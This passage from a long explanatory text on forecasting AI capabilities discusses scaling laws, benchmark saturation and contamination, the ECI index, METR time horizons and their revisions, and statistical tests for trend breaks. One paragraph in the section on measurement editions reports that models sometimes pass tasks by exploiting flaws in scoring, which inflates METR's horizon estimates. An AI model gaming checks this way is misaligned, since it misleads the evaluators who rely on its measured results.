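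Shifts of probability between wrong answers don't average out over hundreds of questions, because each mark depends on which answer has the highest probability, and a shift can change that without any compensating shift elsewhere. Replacing right-or-wrong marks with the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probability on the correct answer, didn't help much. A forecaster would also have to predict the probability of each wrong answer on each question, and Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether anyone can do that accurately.

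### How often a simple curve fits

How common is the problem? Lourie, Hu and Cho went back to 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that scores were predictable from loss. They checked whether each task followed the form

$$y=a\,e^{cL}+b,$$

which is a straight line in $e^{cL}$. Only 18 of the 46 tasks did, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat for a while and then rose sharply.

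The 39% figure depends partly on the formula used. A sigmoid fits tasks with a sharp rise better than this formula does, so a wider choice of curves could describe more than 39% of the tasks. However, fitting a curve after the rise is much easier than predicting the rise beforehand. Gadre et al. found clearer trends in the average over dozens of tasks than in single tasks, which is one reason to prefer composite measures such as the ECI for long-range forecasts.

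Some of the irregularity also comes from how researchers set up their experiments. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of another group that used ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The two teams used different model designs, prompts and numbers of answer choices. Scores on BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, showed no trend in the second study, but only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. One study's count of unpredictable tasks is therefore a poor estimate of how many are unpredictable in general.

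Forecasters also have to choose which text to measure loss on. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models seemed to need less improvement in loss to reach a given score. When they measured the same models' loss on computer code, the C4 models seemed to need less, even though the CoQA scores had not changed.

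Loss is a much better guide to benchmark scores when the training data is held fixed. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or the way they split text into tokens. This is consistent with the 39%, because two models with equal loss can have equal scores even if nobody knows what those scores will be at a lower loss. The finding therefore helps a developer compare two designs on one data mix, but it is much less useful for forecasting next year's models, whose data mix will probably be different.

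The same paper shows that the first step of the method can easily fail when the pilot runs are very small. The team trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. With 4 or 16 combinations, they couldn't fit a reliable scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models are far more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so a forecaster who tunes too little will start with errors in the loss, which the steep part of the score curve can then enlarge.

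### Predicting hard tests from easy ones

An advantage of fitting scores to compute is that anyone can do it with published models. David Owen did this in 2024, pooling models from different families and modelling scores as a sigmoid function of the logarithm of compute. Pooling is a problem because some families score higher than others with the same compute.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way around this. They summarise each model $m$ by a few numbers $S_m$, calculated from its scores on standard benchmarks, and assume that

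$$S_m\approx\theta_f\log C_m+\nu_f,\qquad \sigma^{-1}(E_m)\approx\beta^{\top}S_m+\alpha.$$

In the first equation, $C_m$ is the model's training compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently its family $f$ turns compute into capability. In the second, $E_m$ is the model's error rate on the test to be predicted, and $\sigma^{-1}$ is the function that turns an S-curve into a straight line. The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ have no subscript $f$, so all families share one curve from capability to score.

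Ruan and colleagues found support for both assumptions in 77 models from 21 families. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation in the benchmark scores, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Within a family, that first number rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

Ruan and colleagues then fitted the second equation to 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. They included tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that smaller models seemed to lack the ability entirely and larger ones suddenly had it. With many models plotted, the sudden jumps became steep but smooth curves. Ruan and colleagues could often predict where the rise would occur by using models that did only slightly better than guessing, and these predictions were much more accurate than those based on compute.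 They also registered their curves in May 2024, and the curves for the emergent tasks held up well when tested on 20 new models available by September, including Llama 3.1 405B.

This is probably the best reply to the pessimism of the last few pages, though some of its evidence is thin. Its claim about agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, rests on predicting the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and of GPT-4 alone on another. A bigger limitation for long-range forecasts is that the second equation predicts a model's score on a hard test from the same model's scores on easier tests. For a model that doesn't exist yet, Ruan and colleagues would need the first equation, with values of $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ for a family that nobody has trained. These constants play the same role as the recipe quality $b$ in Ho's equation, and $b$ rises every year. So the method makes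 it much easier to predict a particular score from general capability, but the forecast of general capability remains as uncertain as before.

### Attainable scores instead of average ones

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines how high a score a model can reach with good post-training, given its pre-training compute. This is closer to what a developer with a fixed budget wants to know. Public leaderboards list thousands of models adapted from a much smaller number of base models, but many of the adaptations are poor, so their average score is of limited interest.

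The team therefore estimated a boundary with 98% of the models below it. With $z$ the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute, the boundary is

$$q(z)=y_0+\frac{\Lambda}{1+e^{-(a+bz)}},$$

an S-curve that starts at $y_0$, rises by at most $\Lambda$, and can't fall as compute increases. Ordinary curve fitting would put it through the middle of the points. To push it to the top, the fitting procedure counts a score above the curve about 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below. Using the 98% level instead of the very best score also keeps one freak result from setting the boundary.

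To see whether the boundary moves, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods, running from mid-2022 to March 2025. They fitted the curve on one period and counted how many models in the next lay below it. These are their results for the six benchmarks, with the attainable scores from a single fit that doesn't separate the periods:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Boundary over time |
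|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Difficult reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Moved somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Moved upwards |

"Stable" means that the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This standard is looser than it sounds, because it allows anywhere from 0% to 4% of new models to be above the curve, when the intended share is 2%. It also ignores how far above the curve a model is, although a second measure that accounts for distance was steady on the same four benchmarks. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share under the curve was off by 2.2 points in the next period. A flat line that ignored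 compute was off by 3.6 points, so the gain from knowing a model's compute was fairly modest on this measure.

These tests also covered only the range of compute that the earlier models had reached, and most of the periods were three months long. They show that a relation between compute and attainable score can last from one period to the next, but not that it extends to larger models. Zhang and colleagues also ran a longer, more persuasive check on about 2,400 further models released between April 2024 and March 2026, some of them a year after the leaderboard had closed. The old boundary still lay above the best of these models on most tasks. Mathematics was again the main exception, and the boundary there rose mostly among the models with the most compute.

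The boundaries that moved were those for MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where models without post-training scored far below the boundary. On MMLU-Pro, where the boundary did not move, such models already scored close to it. The boundaries therefore moved on benchmarks where post-training adds a lot, and the horizontal axis leaves out the compute spent on post-training. With six benchmarks this may be a coincidence, but it suggests comparing base models with their post-trained versions before extrapolating a curve from pre-training compute to scores. If the gap is large, a better method of post-training could shift the curve.

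The score attainable with a given amount of compute can stay stable over time while the score attainable at a given model size rises. This happened on MMLU-Pro, where the boundary against compute hardly moved. In a separate fit by model size and date, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 15% to 52% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MATH Level 5, it rose from 3% to 94%. Much of the increase is probably because developers now train models of that size on far more text.

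### Training on the test task

Models can also improve on a benchmark because developers prepare them for that kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". A developer might add worked questions and answers to the pre-training text, or choose the data mix that does best on popular benchmarks. Both practices are legitimate, unlike training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating. They are also practically unavoidable once a benchmark matters commercially. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure gets worse once people aim at it.

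The team tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on two benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and GSM8K for school mathematics. It described accuracy $A$ by

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r,$$

where $r$ is the score from guessing, $C$ is pre-training compute, and $c_e$ is the logarithm of the compute at which scores begin to rise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is a level shift between the two generations. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. A forecaster who had fitted the relation to the older models would have been that far too low about the newer ones, on average.

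Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before the test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. None of these came from the test sets. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, which shrank the gap between them to half a point on both benchmarks. In a second experiment, they gave the extra training to some older models and compared them with older models that hadn't received it. The models with extra training scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the original gaps between newer and older models.

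Question format also affects how newer models compare with older ones. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage when the test compared the probabilities they assigned to each possible answer as a continuation of the question. When the team rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with the four options listed, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Removing the options from MMLU nearly eliminated the newer models' lead there. Newer models had therefore become better at multiple-choice tests, but did not necessarily have more knowledge than older models trained with the same compute.

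Training on 600,000 mathematics problems surely teaches a model some mathematics as well as familiarising it with the test, so the older models may have caught up by gaining, with little training, an ability they had lacked. A later study, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), used reinforcement learning to familiarise base models with a task, then compared them with versions that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions' average lead of 27% almost vanished. But some models that had learned from a stronger model's answers kept an advantage, so familiarity doesn't account for every gain.

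Which scores to use depends on the forecast. Someone predicting published results has to include the level shift, but shouldn't expect another of the same size in the next generation, since a model can become familiar with a format only once. For predicting ability at a given compute, it is better to use scores measured after all models have had the same preparation for the test. Using such scores, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the best performance at a given compute had improved since November 2023 by only about a sixth as much as it had seemed.

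### Tasks on which models score near zero

Preparing models for the task also lowers the compute at which scores begin to rise. Among the older models, MMLU scores rose above chance at about $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP. After training on 64,000 examples of the task, they rose above chance at $5.6\times10^{20}$ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the compute. Many of the smaller models had therefore scored poorly only because they were unprepared for the task. After this training, a linear fit against the logarithm of compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%.

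Fine-tuning may offer a way to forecast performance on tasks that current models fail. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) fine-tuned models that still scored no better than guessing on a task, and used the results to estimate when larger models would manage it without fine-tuning. It tested the method on MMLU and GSM8K, with models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The method needs training examples, which rules out many of the tasks people most want to forecast.

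Finer-grained scoring can also help. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task 0.6% of the time, and raising per-step accuracy to 99% will raise the completion rate to 37%. The share of correct steps would have shown steady progress. But finer-grained scoring doesn't smooth out every jump. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still saw a sharp rise on MMLU after switching to the Brier score.

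Chance also affects whether a model learns a task, at least in small models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tested whether models that differed only in their random starting values could continue a simple repeated sequence of numbers. At the smallest sizes, only some models learned to do it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models did, and larger models tended to learn it earlier in training. A score of zero from one small model is therefore weak evidence that models of that size can't learn the task, and the share of successes over several runs is a better quantity to extrapolate.

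For some tasks there is nothing to extrapolate, because no current model makes any headway and no related test is informative. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued that forecasters should treat these tasks separately. He wrote that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence. For the others, he would start from how hard the task is and what resources it should take. As a warning, he reproduced a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time. The table didn't include question answering, programming or mathematics, so nobody could have extended trends in those tasks.

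Erdil's own estimate starts from the human brain, whose computation he puts at roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second, or about $10^{24}$ over the first 30 years of life. He notes that AI developers already have access to that much computation but lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one, and physical limits suggest that this took fewer than $10^{45}$ operations. Erdil puts the computation the field has used so far at $10^{26}$ to $10^{30}$ operations, and assumes that the total needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between that and $10^{45}$. If the field's total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 orders of magnitude, which gives a chance of up to 20% of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to account for uncertainty about the model, then adds that the true figure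 should be significantly higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The argument against extending a flat line is convincing. A model that has scored zero for three years could score zero for another ten or pass next year, and its past scores are consistent with both. Erdil's alternative estimate is much weaker because it depends heavily on the upper limit. With a limit of $10^{35}$ and a starting point of $10^{30}$, the same calculation gives 60%, and no measurement of AI systems favours one limit over the other.

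## Checking that the measuring scale has not changed

A trend in benchmark scores can shift because the models changed or because the test did. Both often happen at once, since researchers replace tests when models get too good for them. A forecaster who sees a shift should therefore check the test before drawing conclusions about the models. This often takes little work, because many changes in a test show up in its individual questions or in the scores of old models.

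### Saturated, leaked and faulty tests

A benchmark saturates when the best models answer nearly everything correctly. Because the score curve is S-shaped, going from 95% to 98% takes as much improvement as going from 50% to 72%. Mistakes in the answer key also matter most near the top. If one question in twenty has a wrong official answer, a model that makes no mistakes will score 95%, and the forecaster will see a plateau.

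Contamination has the opposite effect. Once test questions and solutions are on the public web, later models can train on them and may then score well from memory. Newer models have usually trained on more recent text, so contamination tends to grow with time and is easy to mistake for progress.

SWE-bench Verified had both problems. It consists of 500 real software tasks, in each of which a model has to change an existing program so that it passes a set of automatic tests. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Frontier models had seen some of the tasks in training. OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

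Faulty problems like these distort a trend more as models improve. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 82 problems reject every solution. A model that solves half of the sound problems then scores 42% instead of 50%, while a model that solves 95% of them scores 79%. The gap grows from 8 points to 16, so the scores understate the progress between the two models. In practice, a model that remembers the official solutions can still pass the faulty problems, so a score well above 84% might be a better sign of contamination than of skill.

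Automatic tests can also be too lenient. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of the programs would have rejected about half of the test-passing solutions that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. If that share stays constant, the trend in scores is unaffected, but the scores still greatly overstate how much useful work the agents can do.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

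Composite measures get around saturation by adding harder benchmarks as the old ones fill up. The usual method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out the version that Epoch AI uses for the ECI:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The discrimination $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores on benchmark $b$ rise as models become more capable. These numbers cannot be observed directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

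An invented example shows how this joins two tests. Let the old test have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1:

| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 4 |

A and B took both tests, and their scores on the old test put them at 1 and 2 on the scale. The new test must have a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 3 to reproduce their scores on it. C's 73% on the new test then puts it at 4, two units ahead of B, although C never took the old test.

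Now suppose A, the weakest model, had scored 5% on the new test instead of 12%. The new test would seem to separate models about twice as sharply, so C's score of 73% would put it only one unit ahead of B, half its previous lead.

The ECI has many more such bridges, with about 200 models and 50 benchmarks by Lewis's count. But the typical model has been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks, and few benchmarks share much of their range. A forecaster can test how much the index depends on the bridges by refitting it without a few of them.

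The method also makes assumptions that more data wouldn't remove. It places all models on a single line from less to more capable, even if one is better at mathematics and another at code. It also fits every benchmark with the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched as needed. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at both ends, which fitted about as well, and that each version explained roughly 87% of the variation. Finally, the method assumes that each benchmark stays equally hard for every model. If a test leaks, it becomes easier only for newer models, and the equation can represent that only as higher capability.

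### From task results to hours

METR's time horizon avoids the bridging problem because all models attempt the same tasks, and METR measures each task's difficulty by how long humans take to complete it. The tasks come from three collections: very short software actions (SWAA), longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity (HCAST), and research-engineering problems (RE-Bench).

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes how METR gets the human times. METR pays testers $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. This makes the times shorter, because testers hurry and failed attempts are excluded. But the testers have never seen the project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the times are probably too long for an expert doing similar work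 in their own job. Lewis cites a METR result in which METR's engineers were about ten times faster than outside testers on tasks from METR's own code.

For each model $j$, METR then fits a curve for the probability $p_j(t)$ of completing a task that takes a human $t$ minutes:

$$\ln\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta_j\log_2 t$$

The odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task length doubles, and $\beta_j$ determines that factor. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the left side is zero, so $h_j=2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of $2^{1.39/\beta_j}$, which is about five when $\beta_j$ is 0.6.

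The 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement, because it comes from the same two-constant curve as the 50% horizon. METR concedes that a model can lower its 80% horizon by getting better at long tasks, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. Lewis describes an equally odd case at 50%. Changing all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter, because the curve gets steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

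These oddities matter most for the newest models. An older model's 50% point lies among tasks of many lengths, of which it solves some and fails others. For a model that solves nearly every task, the curve has to extend past most of the data. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and adds that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

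### The same model in different editions

METR has revised its time horizon estimates several times, including those for Claude Opus 4.5. *How to game the METR plot* gives the model a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. After moving to suite 1.1 in January 2026, METR put the same model at 320 minutes. Lewis's figure from August, after a further correction, is 293 minutes. Combining the first two estimates in one trend would count an 11% increase as progress, although it came from a change in measurement.

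The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The new suite increased the number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which narrowed the error bars for strong models. But since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with suite 1.1.

In March, METR (2026) made a further correction, fixing a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the constants of a fitted curve small. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, probably because the curves of recent models have to be extended further to reach 50%. For example, if a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, its curve reaches 50% at about 10 hours with a slope of $\beta_j=0.6$, but at about 14 hours if the penalty flattens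 the slope to 0.5.

If such a mistake multiplies every horizon by the same number, the trend moves up or down but the doubling time stays the same. If it affects only the newest models, the slope changes too, and it changes more when the data cover a short period. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, and a correction then takes 20% off the last value and nothing off the first. With two years of data, the doubling time rises from 4.0 to 4.2 months. With six months of data, it rises to 5.1 months, which might look like a slowdown.

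A robustness check posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026 supports this. Other reasonable analyses changed the doubling time by less than 10% but changed the horizons by far more. Claims about the pace of progress on METR's tasks are therefore more reliable than claims that models can now do tasks of a certain length.

Cheating can change the estimate much more than a modelling mistake. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in its scoring, and METR looks for such runs with automatic checks and human reviewers. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs with cheating. The highest value is 24 times the lowest, which is equivalent to a year and a half of progress if the estimate doubles every four months. METR didn't consider the figures robust, and two of the three are far above the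 16 hours its tasks could measure.

A forecaster who inherits a series like this can recover part of it by comparing the models that appear in both editions. If their horizons all changed by a similar factor, rescaling the old values is reasonable. If the horizons of the newest models changed more than those of the older ones, as they did in March, a single factor won't correct the old values, and the forecaster should refit the trend on the new edition alone.

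### Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes

Even with perfect data, METR's curve would still rely on the assumption that every doubling of human time $t$ adds the same difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced $\log_2 t$ with a flexible function $f(\log_2 t)$, which never falls but can rise faster at some task lengths than at others. Their fuller model also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty.

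The fitted function was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task in METR's suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the extra flexibility merely fitted noise. They divided the tasks into 79 families of similar tasks and predicted the results for families they had left out of the fit. Their estimates were more accurate than the straight line on all twelve measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizon estimates lay outside METR's original 95% intervals.

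Their analysis also shows why running a model again on the same task adds little information compared with running it on a new one. A model mostly either can do a task or can't. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

The flat stretch does not directly undermine the trend. Nguyen and Fithian accept the exponential growth as an empirical fact. They calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's published estimates. METR's straight line averages over the flat stretch, so in practice its chart follows ability on the whole suite fairly well. The chart's labels in hours are less reliable. In Lee's figures, GPT-4 is at 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 is at 40 minutes in December 2024,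 and most of that increase falls in the range where the time a task takes a human hardly affects how difficult it is for an AI.

Outside software, too, the time a task takes humans can be a poor guide to whether a model will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend its method to questions about videos, and a later study that found the same problem across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. In such fields a time horizon may still rise, but its units mean little.

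### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

METR extended the scale in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evidence on public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

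The earlier figure was about four months, so this could be a slight acceleration. But the difference is about 10%, hardly more than a change of analysis can produce, and METR changed the tasks at the same time. Comparing the two rates would require measuring the same models on both suites. The new upper end of the scale also relies more on judgment than the old one. METR added tasks that it estimates would take humans far longer than the old ones, and even in suite 1.1, 29% of the tasks had no usable measured times and relied on an expert's figure. If experts misjudge week-long tasks by a constant factor, only the level of the trend is wrong, but if they misjudge longer tasks by a larger factor, the doubling time is wrong as well.

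The update also included open-ended tasks, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems with automatic checks, but this is much harder when success is slow to confirm or hard to define.

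Witkin had already objected, in *Against the METR graph*, that METR's tasks were too unlike real work. A computer can score all of them, none involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes. He also considers the sample of human testers small and biased, and concludes that one can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong, because a suite of artificial tasks can still track progress on real ones if the gap between them stays constant. The November results give reason to doubt that it does, because training seems to improve checkable work faster, and Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on real work inside AI companies are far shorter.

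### A scale without equal steps

Lewis's objection applies even to a test with no faulty items. To say that progress is speeding up, we need an interval scale, on which a one-unit difference means the same amount everywhere. Degrees Celsius form such a scale, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale. We can usually tell which of two models is better, but the size of the gap depends on how we measure it.

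Time horizons show the problem most clearly. In the figures Lewis uses, the horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a larger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. On a logarithmic scale the update is 1.3 doublings, which sounds more sensible, but the data don't show that this scale is correct either.

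Lewis also offers an explanation for the exponential curve. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 more percentage points on METR's suite, so a steady rise in the score produces exponential growth in hours. He suggests this happens because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, so a steady gain in ability becomes exponential when converted into human hours. This is plausible, and studies of human test-takers find completion times spread out in about this way. The explanation doesn't make the growth in hours false, and hours are still the relevant unit for someone who wants to know the length of task a model can finish.

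The size of a step on the ECI comes from the assumed S-curve, on which a rise in benchmark score from 27% to 50% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. Lewis adds that researchers design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time, so the scale partly depends on the models it measures.

### Which claims of acceleration survive

Write true capability as $C(t)$ and the published measure as $y=g(C)$, where $g$ is an unknown function that always rises. Then

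$$\ddot y = g'(C)\,\ddot C + g''(C)\,\dot C^2,$$

where each dot stands for a derivative with respect to time. The first term reflects real acceleration. The second comes from the shape of the scale, and it can make steady progress look faster or slower over time. A curve that bends gradually upwards is therefore weak evidence of acceleration, and so is a curve that flattens gradually.

A sudden break is different. If capability grows at rate $s_1$ before some date and $s_2$ after it, the measure's slope goes from $g'(C_0)s_1$ to $g'(C_0)s_2$, where $C_0$ is the capability at the break. The ratio is $s_2/s_1$ on every smooth scale. Ho and colleagues' slopes for the frontier before and after April 2024 differ by a factor of almost two, and no smooth rescaling removes a sharp break of that size. (With noisy data, though, it is easy to mistake a gradual bend for a sharp one.)

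The scale could explain such a break only if it bends at the level the frontier had reached in 2024, and Lewis proposes that it does. SWAA tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter of METR's suite, and progress speeds up at about the point where models have mastered them and move on to HCAST. An HCAST task requires many correct steps in a row, so a small gain in reliability per step raises the score more there. For the ECI, Lewis points to the many mathematics, coding and reasoning benchmarks released from 2024 onwards. On average they discriminate about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and they test what the new reasoning models were good at. The time horizon and the ECI may therefore agree on the acceleration because both began to measure reasoning models on reasoning tasks.

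Lewis's evidence fits this account but doesn't establish it. WeirdML, a benchmark with low discrimination, showed no acceleration, as he would expect, but a single benchmark can miss a change for many reasons. The ECI's equation is also meant to correct for differences in discrimination, and Lewis concedes that it may have done so properly. Developers greatly changed how they train models when they introduced reasoning models, so a real acceleration at that time wouldn't be surprising.

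Models behind the frontier could help show whether the acceleration comes from the scale or from reasoning training. If it comes from the scale, a slower developer's scores should start rising faster when they reach the same level, perhaps a year later, however its models are trained. If reasoning training caused it, the scores should start rising faster when the developer adopts that training. These two dates may coincide, so the best test cases are models that pass that level without reasoning training.

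Some comparisons depend only on the order in which the scale ranks models. Suppose one developer takes twelve months to get from 130 to 140 on the ECI, and another takes eight. The second is faster, and no rescaling that preserves the order can change this, because both crossed the same two marks. The spacing of the scale does matter for judging whether the second developer then slowed down between 140 and 150.

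Forecasting the next score on a test requires that the test stay the same and the fitted pattern continue, but not that the steps on its scale be equal. The choice of pattern is still open. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) shows that four different curves fit the data from suite 1.1 about equally well but give very different forecasts. A forecast of a time horizon should also name the edition of the suite, the success rate and the rule for scoring cheating, because without these details GPT-5.6 Sol's results could have confirmed a forecast of either 12 hours or 200 hours.

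## Testing a capability trend for a break

Even when the test stays the same, the slope of a trend can depend on which models go into the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% time horizon, which differ mainly in how far back the data go. The longest horizon in its table is 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. If the horizon keeps doubling every $d$ days, a year later it will be

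$$h=320\times 2^{365/d}\ \text{minutes.}$$

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Forecast after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The highest forecast is almost five times the lowest. METR's confidence interval for the middle doubling time, 107 to 161 days, gives forecasts of 26 to 57 hours, so the choice of starting year matters more than the random error within one fit. The longest series gives the best estimate if the trend never changed, because it has the most data, but if growth sped up in 2024, including the older models makes the estimated growth rate too low.

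The doubling time gets shorter as the starting year gets later, which suggests a speed-up. But all three fits include the newest models, so they are not independent evidence, and METR reports no interval for the fit since 2024. A similar comparison a few months earlier gave little reason to report a break. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the growth rate for 2023–2025 was within 11% of the rate for 2019–2025.

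### A date chosen in advance

The oldest of the standard tests, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, requires the forecaster to pick a date before looking at the scores. Suppose the date is the release of the first reasoning models in September 2024. The forecaster fits one straight line to all $n$ scores and adds up its squared errors to get $S_0$. Then they fit one line to the scores before the date and another to the scores after it, with squared errors $S_1$ and $S_2$. The test statistic is

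$$F=\frac{(S_0-S_1-S_2)/2}{(S_1+S_2)/(n-4)}.$$

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, since they have two more constants. The numerator of $F$ is the improvement per extra constant, and the denominator is the noise that remains. With 17 scores, $F$ has to exceed 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level, so the second line has to remove at least 37% of the squared error. A large $F$ can come from a jump in level, a change of slope or both.

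This test is hard to use for AI because the break date should be chosen without looking at the data, and everyone who works on these forecasts has seen the charts. Someone who picks September 2024 because scores rose quickly afterwards has already searched for the break by eye.

### Searching for the date

It is more honest to make the search part of the test. The forecaster calculates $F$ for every possible date, leaving out those near either end, where one of the two lines would have too few points, and takes the largest value:

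$$\sup F=\max_{k}F(k).$$

The largest of many values tends to be high even when nothing has changed. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true rate is lower, but still well above 5%. Donald Andrews worked out the correct thresholds in 1993. For two constants and a search over the middle 70% of a large sample, the 5% threshold is about 5.9 instead of 3.0. His tables don't cover a straight line against time, so forecasters have to simulate the threshold for that case.

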